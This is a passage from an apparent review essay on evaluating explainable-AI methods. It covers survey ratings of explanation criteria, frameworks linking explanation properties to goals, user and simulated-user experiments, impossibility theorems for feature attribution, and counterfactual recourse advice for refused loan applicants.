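One way to test such assignments is to ask people what they want from an explanation. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers. The researchers collected 12 criteria from earlier literature and described six situations in which someone might want an explanation:

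- improving a model, for example by debugging it
- assessing what an AI system can and cannot do
- using its recommendation to make a decision
- adapting the system so that it behaves differently
- learning about the subject from the system
- auditing the system, for example for legal compliance

Each specialist considered one application, either personal investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The specialists rated the importance of all 12 criteria in each situation from 1 to 5. Two of them did not rate the first situation because they had no experience of developing models.

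Liao and colleagues recruited crowd workers who owned financial assets and asked all of them to consider an investment tool. The workers first learned the criteria through 12 exercises about film recommendations, and had to get at least half of them right. They did not rate how important the criteria were for improving a model, because most had never built one. The researchers excluded five further workers who had finished in less than ten minutes.

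Both groups rated faithfulness highest overall, with an average of 4.30 among specialists and 4.38 among crowd workers. Close behind came communicating how certain the model is and "translucence", which means being open about the explanation's own limitations. Neither is on Hashemi's list. Compactness, the closest criterion to sparsity, averaged 3.45 among specialists and 2.98 among crowd workers. The specialists' ratings for six of the criteria were:

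| Criterion | Improving | Assessing | Deciding | Adapting | Learning | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Stability (robustness) | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 |
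| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 3.03 |

The importance of completeness varies most, from 3.11 for making a decision to 4.37 for auditing. One specialist explained that completeness matters to someone who wants to understand the whole system, while someone deciding on a single case has a greater need to know how certain the prediction is. Comprehensibility is less important for auditing and adapting the system, where people can take their time.

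These differences support the view that a property's importance depends on the goal, but the evidence is modest. The test of whether the specialists' ratings of the criteria depended on the situation gave p = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 26 such studies. The reported test statistic, F = 3.351, corresponds to a far smaller p-value, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the five applications, but with only about seven specialists for each, they could easily have missed a real difference.

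The survey is relevant to only part of Hashemi's mapping. Only two of Hashemi's seven properties, sparsity and actionability, closely resemble any of the survey's 12 criteria, and Liao and colleagues define actionability more broadly, as helping someone decide what to do next. They also left out situations in which people contest a decision, so nobody in the survey was in the position of the refused loan applicant.

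Where the two can be compared, the ratings do not fit the mapping well. Hashemi expects non-experts to want short explanations, but the crowd workers valued compactness less than the specialists did. For making a decision, they rated compactness 2.84, the lowest of the 12 criteria, and comprehensibility 4.19. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may really want explanations that are easy to understand, and short ones are not always easy. For example, "Debt: +3" is very short, but the loan applicant could easily misread it.

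The two groups also disagreed about whether the system or the user should tailor an explanation. For adapting a system, crowd workers gave personalisation an average rating of 4.09, while specialists gave it 2.94. The specialists preferred interactive explanations, which let users ask further questions. Liao and colleagues suspect that the specialists may have been influenced by researchers' growing interest in interactivity, while users would rather the system adjusted itself. This is a reason to be cautious about any mapping that experts draw up for other people.

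Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when choosing a method. A developer would score each method on every criterion, multiply each score by the importance of the criterion for the situation, and add up the results:

suitability = Σ importance of criterion × method's score on criterion

They illustrate this with explanations that show similar examples. Such explanations may be easy to understand and communicate uncertainty well but be weak on stability and completeness. They expect these explanations to score well for making decisions and badly for improving or auditing a model.

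The published ratings hardly support this. If the method scores 1 on its two strong criteria and 0 on its two weak ones, and we ignore the rest, weighting by the specialists' ratings gives it 3.97 + 4.26 = 8.23 for making decisions and 3.94 + 4.24 = 8.18 for improving a model, which is practically the same. Auditing is somewhat lower, at 3.49 + 4.00 = 7.49. The weights are too similar to distinguish most situations, because people rated nearly everything as at least fairly important. A developer could exaggerate the differences by rescaling the weights, but would then have to justify the new scale.

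One difficulty is that participants could rate an explanation's faithfulness, completeness and brevity all as very important, even though a complete explanation of a large model cannot be brief. They were also rating descriptions of criteria for imagined tasks. Most people will agree that an explanation should be truthful, but this does not show that they would notice a false one or make worse decisions because of it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match behaviour and recommend experiments to check.

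*“Good” XAI Design*, a Georgia Tech study, examined how commonly recommended properties of explanations affected 87 members of the public in everyday scenarios. Participants valued comprehensibility most. The study also found that contrastivity (explaining why this outcome occurred and not another) may have negative effects overall, which is a problem for checklists that include it, such as the Co-12. Crowd workers in an earlier survey ranked comprehensibility only fifth, possibly because Liao and colleagues, who ran that survey, chose applications in which mistakes have serious consequences.

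An explanation can also be unpopular with the people it is meant to help. Hashemi cites a study by Matz and Luo in the Swedish credit-scoring industry, which compared prototypes based on SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Users trusted the SHAP prototype most and found it the most useful. They understood the system least with counterfactual explanations, which Hashemi nevertheless recommends for people who want to change a decision. An applicant can dislike an explanation and still get a loan by following it, so the results do not prove that recommendation wrong. But a bank that chose its explanations by popularity might choose a different method from one that followed the mapping.

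### Goals that rest on other properties

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the term "desiderata" for the interests, needs and demands that different groups bring to AI systems, such as fairness, trust and accountability. In their model, an explanation provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding may then help to satisfy a desideratum. A property such as sparsity can therefore serve a goal only if it improves the reader's understanding in a way relevant to that goal. Hashemi's tables link properties to goals without including understanding as a step.

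Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, credit Langer and colleagues with showing that different people have different priorities. But they object that such surveys list desiderata as though faithfulness, trust and legal compliance were goals of the same kind. In their view, many desiderata depend on others, and the higher-level goals of trust and accountability rest on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness.

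To sort desiderata, Zhang and colleagues ask three things about each one:

- What does it apply to? It could be the AI model, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution.
- What is it for? It may provide knowledge, guide action, prevent harm, shape how people experience the system or help to justify its use.
- Why should anyone accept it? The grounds may be a measurable fact, usefulness for some further end, an ethical value or a higher-level rule such as a law.

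Zhang and colleagues treat fairness mainly as a property of the AI model rather than its explanations. If a lending model discriminates, the bank has to change the model, and a better explanation can only help someone discover the problem. Trust is a state of the people who use the model. Accountability depends on institutions, so no explanation method can provide it if nobody has the power to make the bank answer for its decisions.

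Zhang and colleagues turn this analysis into three steps: map which desiderata depend on which, check what is technically feasible, and define a task that researchers can measure. Suppose a regulator wants to hold the bank accountable for its refusals. The regulator needs explanations that give the real reasons for the refusals (faithfulness) and do not change arbitrarily between similar applicants (robustness). Researchers would then check whether any method can provide both for the bank's model. If one can, they could build a lending model with a known discriminatory rule and measure how often auditors who use the explanations find the rule.

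This approach also suggests why Hashemi's table assigns every available property to trust, moral values and law. These aims are so broad that almost any good quality of an explanation could contribute to them. Changing a loan decision is a specific task, so it is easier to say what the applicant needs from an explanation. Dividing trust into smaller tasks, such as recognising when a prediction is likely to be wrong, might produce more useful assignments of properties.

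The view that properties depend on the user and the goal also allows for some common standards. Faithfulness, for example, could be required for many goals, while the need for other properties varies. The survey by Liao and colleagues is consistent with this. Ratings of the four criteria that specialists scored highest overall, which include faithfulness and stability, varied by about half a point or less between situations, while ratings of completeness, personalisation, interactivity and compactness each varied by around a point or more. The difference may be partly because ratings near the top of a five-point scale have less room to vary.

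People can trust a false explanation, however, as Jacovi and Goldberg's judge does, so trust does not require faithfulness. Faithfulness is more plausibly necessary for justified trust, at least when the justification is supposed to come from knowing how the model works. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee trust, because a customer may not understand it or may learn from it that the model is unreliable.

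Zhang and colleagues based their classification on a literature review and on discussion across computer science and philosophy. They describe their judgments as interpretive, and another team might disagree about which purposes depend on which properties. An experiment like the one with the discriminatory rule could settle some of these disagreements. If auditors found the rule equally often with more and less faithful explanations, it would be hard to argue that this kind of auditing depends on faithfulness.

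## The view that properties must be tested on tasks

More sceptical researchers would run experiments of this kind before recommending any property. They treat "refused applicants need short explanations" as a hypothesis. To confirm it, they would want someone to give short explanations to some applicants and long ones to others, and see which group gets more loans. They would not accept an argument about human memory, or ratings like those Liao and colleagues collected, as a substitute for that comparison.

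### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded tests put real users to work on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to check how well explanations written by humans help with the same task, as a baseline.
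- Human-grounded tests give a simplified task to members of the public. Participants might see an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally grounded tests involve no people. A formula, such as the number of features mentioned, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Formulas take little computation, but they rely on earlier evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly once experiments with people have shown that the formula measures something useful. A researcher who reports that a new method gives sparser explanations than competing methods assumes that someone has already shown that sparsity helps. Machine learning often lacks that evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that far more papers test faithfulness than include a user study.

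To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could then look for hidden factors that make tasks alike and use them to pick promising methods for a new task, much as a film service uses the ratings of similar viewers to predict what someone will enjoy. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that these factors include the user's available time, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. Hashemi's mapping bases recommendations on similar guesses, while Doshi-Velez and Kim call theirs hypotheses and propose testing them one at a time in simplified experiments.

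Even an experiment with the right users can mislead if the task differs from their actual work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024) revisits an earlier study of online fraud detection and removes several of its simplifications. In the more realistic version, three popular explanation methods gave no detectable benefit.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision

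Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this view as a formula. A person has to choose an action a without knowing some fact s about the world, and the payoff u(a, s) depends on both. Without further information, the best the person can do is to pick the action with the highest average payoff. With a signal v, such as an explanation, the person can choose a different action for each value of v. The signal is worth the improvement:

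Δ = E [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ] − maxₐ E( u(a, s) )

E stands for an average. The outer average in the first term runs over all the signals the person might receive.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the set-up with a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the doctor performs it and the patient has the disease, 0 if the doctor performs it on a healthy patient, and 0.5 if there is no biopsy. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease (an invented figure). Performing a biopsy on everyone gives an average payoff of 0.3 and performing none gives 0.5, so the doctor's best policy without further information is to perform none.

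Suppose a saliency map highlights the lung in 40% of patients. Of these, 60% have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. The doctor should biopsy only the highlighted patients, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54, which is 0.04 more than without the map.

If only 45% of the highlighted patients had the disease, and 20% of the rest, the map would still carry information about who is ill. But the expected value of a biopsy would be 0.45 for the highlighted patients, below 0.5, so the doctor would never perform one. The map would therefore not improve this decision, however faithful or robust it was.

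A saliency map is computed from the X-ray and the model's prediction, so it cannot contain any information about the patient that they lack. Guo and colleagues use the formula to prove that an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from the explanation. Anyone who expects an explanation to help is therefore assuming that people miss some of the information in the X-ray, and that the explanation makes it easier to extract.

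For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure three quantities. The theoretical value is how much better an ideal reasoner would do with the full input than with no information, and it shows whether the decision leaves any room for improvement. The human-complementary value is the part of that possible gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the difference an explanation makes to people's actual results in a randomised experiment, and it can be negative. They used hospital X-rays and the payoffs above to estimate a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor without information would achieve.

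The zero-gain proof assumes that the model is fixed and that the unknown fact is about the patient. An auditor, however, is trying to learn about the model. For example, two lending formulas might refuse the same applicant, one because of debt and the other because of a forbidden feature. The application and the refusal would be the same in both cases, so even an ideal auditor could learn from a faithful explanation.

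Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error for the real and random highlights overlap, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to have come from true information about the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and every type of explanation changed accuracy by 2 points or less. Guo and colleagues point out that the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used in their own judgments. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without any explanations.

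They also ran a new test that bears on sparsity. They trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data that did not. The task was to tell which was which. The explanations listed between one and five features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. An ideal reasoner gained more from each feature up to the third and almost nothing afterwards. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five.

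The shortest explanations were the least useful for this task. But the usual argument for sparsity is that people can hold only a few things in mind, and a language model with the whole list in its input does not have that limit. People might do worse with five features than with three.

### Simulated users

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested properties instead of methods because they were dissatisfied with studies that compare one named method with another. LIME performed best in one study of how well people predict the effect of a change, while a method based on typical examples performed best in another, and neither result shows which property of the explanation made the difference. Their procedure, XAIsim2real, constructs explanations that have a chosen property, tests them on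 simulated users, and then tests the most promising combinations on real people.

Each explanation in their study is a list of weights w, with one weight for each feature of the input x. Nofshin and colleagues took three formulas from earlier work. A lower number is better in all of them:

sparsity loss = number of features with a weight other than 0

faithfulness loss = E [ ( f(x′) − x′·w )² ]

robustness loss = max ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

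The faithfulness formula compares the weighted sum of the features with the model's output f(x′) at inputs x′ near x. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, Nofshin and colleagues instead count how often the weights give the wrong answer. The robustness formula compares the weights at x with the weights w′ at every point within a set distance of x, and takes the largest change relative to the distance.

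For the loan model, LIME's weights of 2, 1 and −3 have a sparsity loss of 3. They get a perfect 0 on the other two formulas because they reproduce every applicant's score and never change. SHAP's values of −2, −3 and 3 would give the refused applicant a score of −9 instead of 5, so the faithfulness formula counts them as very unfaithful. The study's findings about "faithfulness" apply only to faithfulness as this formula measures it.

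Nofshin and colleagues prepared four types of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. They made each type as faithful as its other requirements allowed. Users then faced one of three tasks:

- Detecting a forbidden feature: did the model use a feature that it should not have used?
- Predicting the effect of a change: will the output go up or down if one feature changes by a given amount?
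- Predicting the output: what will the model decide for this input?

The properties conflict only if the model is complicated enough, so Nofshin and colleagues invented three models that would force a choice. One bases each decision on a single feature, but which feature it uses varies from case to case. Another uses ten features and changes their weights abruptly between regions. The third adds a wave to a steady trend for each feature:

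f(x) = Σ [ 5 × sin(20 × x_d) + w_d × x_d ]

A faithful explanation of this model follows the wave near one input, while a robust one describes the trend.

The simulated users were small decision trees, which reached each answer through at most two yes-or-no checks. Each tree was trained on 10 examples with correct answers and then tested on 500 questions. Nofshin and colleagues rounded the numbers the trees received, since people would probably do the same. They also created a simulated user with limited attention, which used only the two largest weights when predicting an output.

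Three tasks, three models and two kinds of user gave 18 combinations. The type of explanation made a clear difference in ten of them, and Nofshin and colleagues chose four to test on people. They predicted that faithful explanations would be best for detecting a forbidden feature and robust ones for predicting the effect of a change. For predicting the output, they expected faithful and sparse explanations to do equally well when users had plenty of time, and sparse ones to do better under time pressure.

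### Testing the predictions on people

Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed a check that they understood the material. They randomly assigned participants to one of the four types of explanation, and the 16 resulting groups had a median size of 10. They set the tasks in an alien hospital to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. Participants diagnosed aliens from measurements such as glow and antenna length, or checked whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement. The explanation appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Participants studied 10 solved cases, wrote down a strategy, and answered 30 questions. In the version with time pressure, they could see a countdown.

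The simulations had produced 17 specific predictions that one type of explanation would beat another. Seven held for all participants. When Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring half of each group, 13 held. The table shows how the expected winner did:

| Task | Expected winner | All participants | Top-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden feature | faithful | beat all three others | beat all three others |
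| Predicting the effect of a change | robust | clearly beat only sparse | beat all three others |
| Predicting the output, no time pressure | faithful and sparse, equally | faithful beat only sparse-and-robust; sparse beat neither robust type | faithful beat both robust types; sparse beat neither |
| Predicting the output, time pressure | sparse | no significant differences | beat all three others |

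The result for forbidden features is the most convincing. It makes sense because a sparse explanation might leave out a forbidden feature with a small weight, and a robust one might average it away. People did even better than the simulated users on this task, because many noticed that they only had to check whether the weight was exactly zero, while the simulated users applied a cut-off that was too high.

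The figure of 13 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the researchers then selected people by the scores they wanted to compare. Suppose four people with one explanation score 12, 14, 16 and 18, and four with another score 5, 10, 20 and 25. Both groups average 15, so neither explanation is better overall. But the top halves average 17 and 22.5, so the second explanation looks clearly better only because its scores are more spread out. Dropping the low scorers also reduces the variation within each group, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

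Nofshin and colleagues looked at high scorers because, under some conditions, participants seemed to split into people who had worked out how to use the explanation and people who were guessing. The high scorers' results suggest what an explanation can do for someone who understands it. But a bank that sends explanations to every refused applicant needs to know how everyone does, so the relevant figure is 7 out of 17. Even this may be optimistic, because the comprehension check had already removed nearly half of the recruits.

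An experiment with about 10 people per group will detect only large differences, so some of the ten predictions that failed among all participants may be true. The study also gives little support to the prediction that faithful and sparse explanations are equally good without time pressure, because an experiment this small would often miss a difference between them. The evidence on sparsity is especially weak. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure could explain why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that compactness matters for predicting outputs while other researchers emphasised faithfulness, but their suggestion depends on a result that appeared only among top scorers.

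Many participants who received robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the trend from the solved cases. Nofshin and colleagues suspect that these explanations were easier to disregard because they never changed. No group worked without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether robust explanations helped people or only distracted them less than the other explanations did.

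The size of the changes matters too. In a sample question from this task, one measurement changed by 15 units. If its trend has a slope of 20, the trend moves the output by 300 and the wave moves it by at most 10, so the trend decides the answer. But the slope of the combined curve at any single point lies between −80 and 120, and it is negative about 44% of the time. An explanation that followed the curve closely would therefore often predict the wrong direction for a large change, though it would predict the effect of a very small change better than a robust explanation would. The experiment supports using robust explanations to predict the effects of large changes in a model with a steady trend, but it does not show a general link between robustness and "what if" questions.

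Other choices limit how far the results apply. Nofshin and colleagues picked 10 of the 30 test questions because simulated users had answered them correctly with the expected winner. They balanced these with 10 that the simulated users had got wrong and 10 on which the explanation had made no difference. Because they knew their models' formulas, they could also construct explanations with the desired properties directly. When they tried to find such explanations by random search instead, the results were too similar to compare. Using alien medicine removes prior knowledge, which makes the experiment cleaner but less like work in a bank, where an experienced loan officer may recognise a suspicious explanation immediately.

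### Attributions that are no better than guessing

A mathematical proof can sometimes show, without testing any users, that a property does not ensure that an explanation is useful for a task. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy two of the axioms for dividing credit. These are completeness (the contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity (if models are added together, so are their contributions). The paper proves that, for some questions about how a model behaves near an input, any method that satisfies both axioms can leave the user no better off than guessing.

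A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method must therefore give the feature a contribution of 1 in both cases. But if the feature rises slightly from 1, f's output goes up and g's goes down, because their slopes there are 1 and −2. A user who sees only the contribution cannot tell which will happen.

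Suppose the user answers "up" with probability q after seeing a contribution of 1. Then the user is right about f with probability q and right about g with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who had not seen the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for models with many features, a user's success rates on the two possible answers cannot add up to more than 1 in the worst case.

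The theorem assumes a class of models rich enough that a model can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. In the loan example, income contributed −2 under SHAP, and the applicant's income was 1 unit below the average. Dividing −2 by −1 gives the correct slope of 2, so someone who knew that the formula was linear could recover the effect of a raise.

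The theorem shows that the axioms cannot guarantee success, so users need some other reason to believe that their model is well behaved. Because it concerns the worst case, it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most real models. A particular network might be nearly linear between the baseline and the input. The proof also does not apply to LIME, which fits a line near the input and does not have to satisfy completeness.

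Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has stated the question precisely, running the model several times may answer it better than a complicated attribution method. To find out what a small increase in the input does to g, a developer can compute g(1.1) = 0.77 and see that the output has fallen from 1. This requires access to the model, and a developer who doesn't yet know which feature is causing trouble may have too many possibilities to try.

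Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If salary and job grade carry nearly the same information, for example, the choice of which to rank higher is arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over many models. But that average may be the wrong measure for a developer who needs to know what one particular model does, so the choice of which property to give up still depends on the task.

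### Costs, changing uses and understanding

One objection is that testing every property on every task would take too much time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that cost and delay already discourage machine-learning researchers from running user studies.

Researchers can reduce the cost of testing by working in stages. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) recommends using cheap, less reliable tests to narrow down the candidates before running a full study with real users. It also recommends including a comparison with no explanation. One of these cheap tests uses simulated users. Before XAIsim2real, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* used them to choose which explanations to show people. Simulations can save money only if they rarely discard useful explanations, and a simulated user built on wrong assumptions about people might discard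 them.

Experiments with the public need not be expensive. Nofshin and colleagues paid 12 dollars an hour for a session with a median length of 18 minutes, or 3.60 dollars per person. Even if all 287 recruits had received that amount, basic wages would have totaled about 1,000 dollars. A common rule of thumb calls for 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 16 groups and the same pass rate on the comprehension check, that would mean about 1,900 recruits and 7,000 dollars in wages. Experiments with doctors or loan officers, who are often the people whose performance matters, would cost far more.

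Another objection is that uses change. A bank might test explanations for loan officers and later want to send them to customers. Repeating the tests for each new use would be impractical, and general standards avoid this problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest looking for factors that tasks share, so that results from one task help to predict results on another. Nofshin and colleagues hope that properties will transfer better than named methods, because a property is closer to the reason an explanation works. Their results are a reason for caution, since the best explanation can depend on something as specific as the size of the change.

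Guo and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where the payoffs are uncertain. One doctor might perform a biopsy if the risk of disease is 10%, another only if it is 40%. Guo and colleagues calculate the value of an explanation at every such threshold and report the lowest value. If one explanation is at least as informative as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about the same unknown fact, provided the user can extract the information it contains. This guarantee does not cover decisions about a different fact. An explanation that helps a loan officer judge whether an applicant will repay may not help the applicant work out how to get a loan.

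Finally, some people want to understand a model but have no decision to make. Doshi-Velez and Kim include scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting explanations, but admit that nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt from their criticism research on models' inner workings whose main aim is scientific.

Tests can still measure some kinds of understanding. Predicting a model's output, as the alien doctors did, is one example. Guo and colleagues also show how to replace an action with a stated belief. A researcher asks how likely it is that the model will approve a certain applicant, and scores the answer p with a rule such as

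score = 1 − (p − s)²

where s is 1 if the model approves and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 70% gets the best average score by saying 70%, so the rule rewards people for reporting their true beliefs. If an explanation raises these scores, it has improved their understanding of that aspect of the model.

However, the researcher has to choose the questions in advance. A scientist exploring an unfamiliar network may be looking for something nobody has thought to ask about, such as an unexpected way of representing dates. An experiment could count how many such discoveries people make with different explanations and check whether the discoveries are correct, but the researcher could score them only after people had made them.

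## Explanations for changing a decision

Unlike a scientist exploring an unfamiliar network, an applicant refused by a bank can define success in advance as approval of their next application. Researchers had this goal in mind when they defined most of the seven properties mathematically.

### The nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the input closest to the applicant's own that gets the desired output. They solve their formula repeatedly, giving more weight to the output each time, until the output is close enough to the target. They start from several random points because a search can get stuck and because different end points give the applicant several options. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the changed input and seeing whether the decision changes.

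Which approved input is closest depends on how the search measures distance. The loan applicant, with an income of 30,000 euros, two years in the job and a debt of 10,000 euros, is one point short of approval. If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest approved input differs only in debt, which is about 3,333 euros lower. It differs in all three features if distance is the length of the straight line between the two inputs.

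| Change (in the formula's units) | Summed distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Income +0.143, years in job +0.071, debt −0.214 | 0.429 | 0.267 |

With summed distance, the last euro of repayment adds as much to the total as the first. The plan with the smallest distance therefore changes only the feature that earns the most points per unit, which is debt. Straight-line distance squares the changes, so each further step in the same feature adds more to the total than the one before. Eventually a change in another feature adds less for the same gain in points, and the best plan changes all the features in proportion to their weights in the formula. Summed distance thus tends to produce sparse advice even without a limit on the number of features.

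The nearest change also depends on the units. The calculation treats 10,000 euros and one year as equally large changes only because of how the bank wrote its formula. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a person's value from the median. Suppose this is 20,000 euros for income, 10,000 euros for debt and three years for time in the job. Earning 5,000 euros more is then a change of 0.25, while paying off 3,333 euros of debt or waiting a year is a change of 0.33, so the nearest change is now a raise.

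Wachter and colleagues show that an unsuitable distance measure can produce useless suggestions. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission-test score and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 and barely changed the test score, which has a much wider range. With summed distance and the correction for spread, the grade averages stayed the same and the test scores changed by believable amounts. But for two black students, the smallest change also included changing their race to white. An auditor would want to know that the network's predictions depended on race, but the students could not act on that suggestion.

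### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, deal with such advice by searching over actions:

minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

Here *a* lists the changes, and the action set A(x) contains every change open to a person with features x. For birthplace, the only permitted change is zero. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can give up two credit cards but not half a card. The method lays out the permitted values on a grid and passes the problem to a standard solver. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none exists.

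The proof is valuable because some people have no way to get approved. An applicant who earns 10,000 euros, has just started a job and owes nothing has a score of 2. If this person can at most double their income and wait one year, the best possible score is 4 + 1 = 5, so no advice will help within the year. An ordinary search that found nothing might have missed something. The proof is available only for linear models. Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating other models with a linear one near the applicant, which may find useful actions but cannot prove that there are none. A bank that insists on a model-agnostic method therefore cannot get this kind of proof.

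Ustun and colleagues used their method to audit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They measured the difficulty of an action by its largest shift in percentiles, so moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income has a difficulty of 0.20. When they increased a penalty that makes a model use fewer features, prediction errors hardly changed, but some people had no action left that would change the decision. For those who still had one, the median difficulty rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The penalty had removed features that people could change but kept one that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults. A model with few features is easier to explain, but it can leave applicants with fewer ways to change the decision.

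Another proposal is to give people a "flipset", a list of the easiest ways to change the decision, each using a different combination of features. In one example, a customer could get credit by making a payment of 790 dollars. A second option lowered the payment to 515 dollars but required one more month with a zero balance, and a third lowered it to 500 dollars but required changes to three features. A customer short of cash might well prefer the third option, even though it requires the most changes.

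To rank such options, Ustun and colleagues assume that a feature gets harder to improve the further ahead a person already is. They score the difficulty of an improvement as the logarithm of the share of people above the old value divided by the share above the new one. (The printed formula inverts the fraction, which would give improvements negative scores.) Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile scores log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69, more than six times the score for going from the 50th to the 55th.

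People write the rules for an action set, and those rules can fail to exclude bad advice. One published flipset, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This change is possible, but no bank should recommend it. Flipsets also leave out the features that have to stay the same, so someone could follow the advice, change something else and be refused again. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing those features too, or asking for slightly more than the minimum change as a safety margin.

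### What people say they would do

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, a 2025 study from the University of Tartu, analysed how 206 people rated counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness and complexity. Complexity appeared to be independent of the other ratings, which suggests that more detailed explanations need not make people less satisfied.

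*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) comes closer to the applicant's situation. In two interview sessions, 43 participants saw pairs of plans for getting a loan and chose the one they would be more willing to act on. The researchers used choices from the first session to learn how much each person minded changing each feature. A distance measure based on these preferences predicted the preferred plan about 84% of the time, which the researchers describe as a 34% improvement over standard measures such as plain distance. That would put plain distance at about 63% if the improvement is relative, or about 50%, the same as chance, if it is in percentage points.

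Other studies also support taking individual preferences into account. According to the summary in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactual explanations more actionable than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable decision. But a counterfactual that does not suit the person may be worse than such a list. People also prefer personalised plans to generic ones and are more satisfied when they can express their preferences. This could help explain why users in the Swedish credit study by Matz and Luo preferred SHAP to counterfactuals, but nobody has tested this.

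These results are a reason to doubt that the plan with the fewest changes is usually best. They are weaker evidence about which plans would get people loans, because choosing a plan in an interview is much easier than paying off a debt. Participants may also underestimate how hard it is to change several things at once.

### Changes that resemble real cases

Each feature change in a suggested action can be possible on its own, but the changes together can still produce an unusual combination. Wachter and colleagues cite research showing that a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier assign a different label. The altered image is close to the original but slightly outside the range of real images. A counterfactual for a loan can similarly fall outside the range of real applicants, where the model's prediction may be unreliable. The bank might then approve a loan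 for someone who defaults.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, therefore look for a route through common cases instead of a single nearby point. Their method treats the people in the data as stops on a map and connects those who are similar. The cost of going from one to the next is

−log(density halfway between them) × distance

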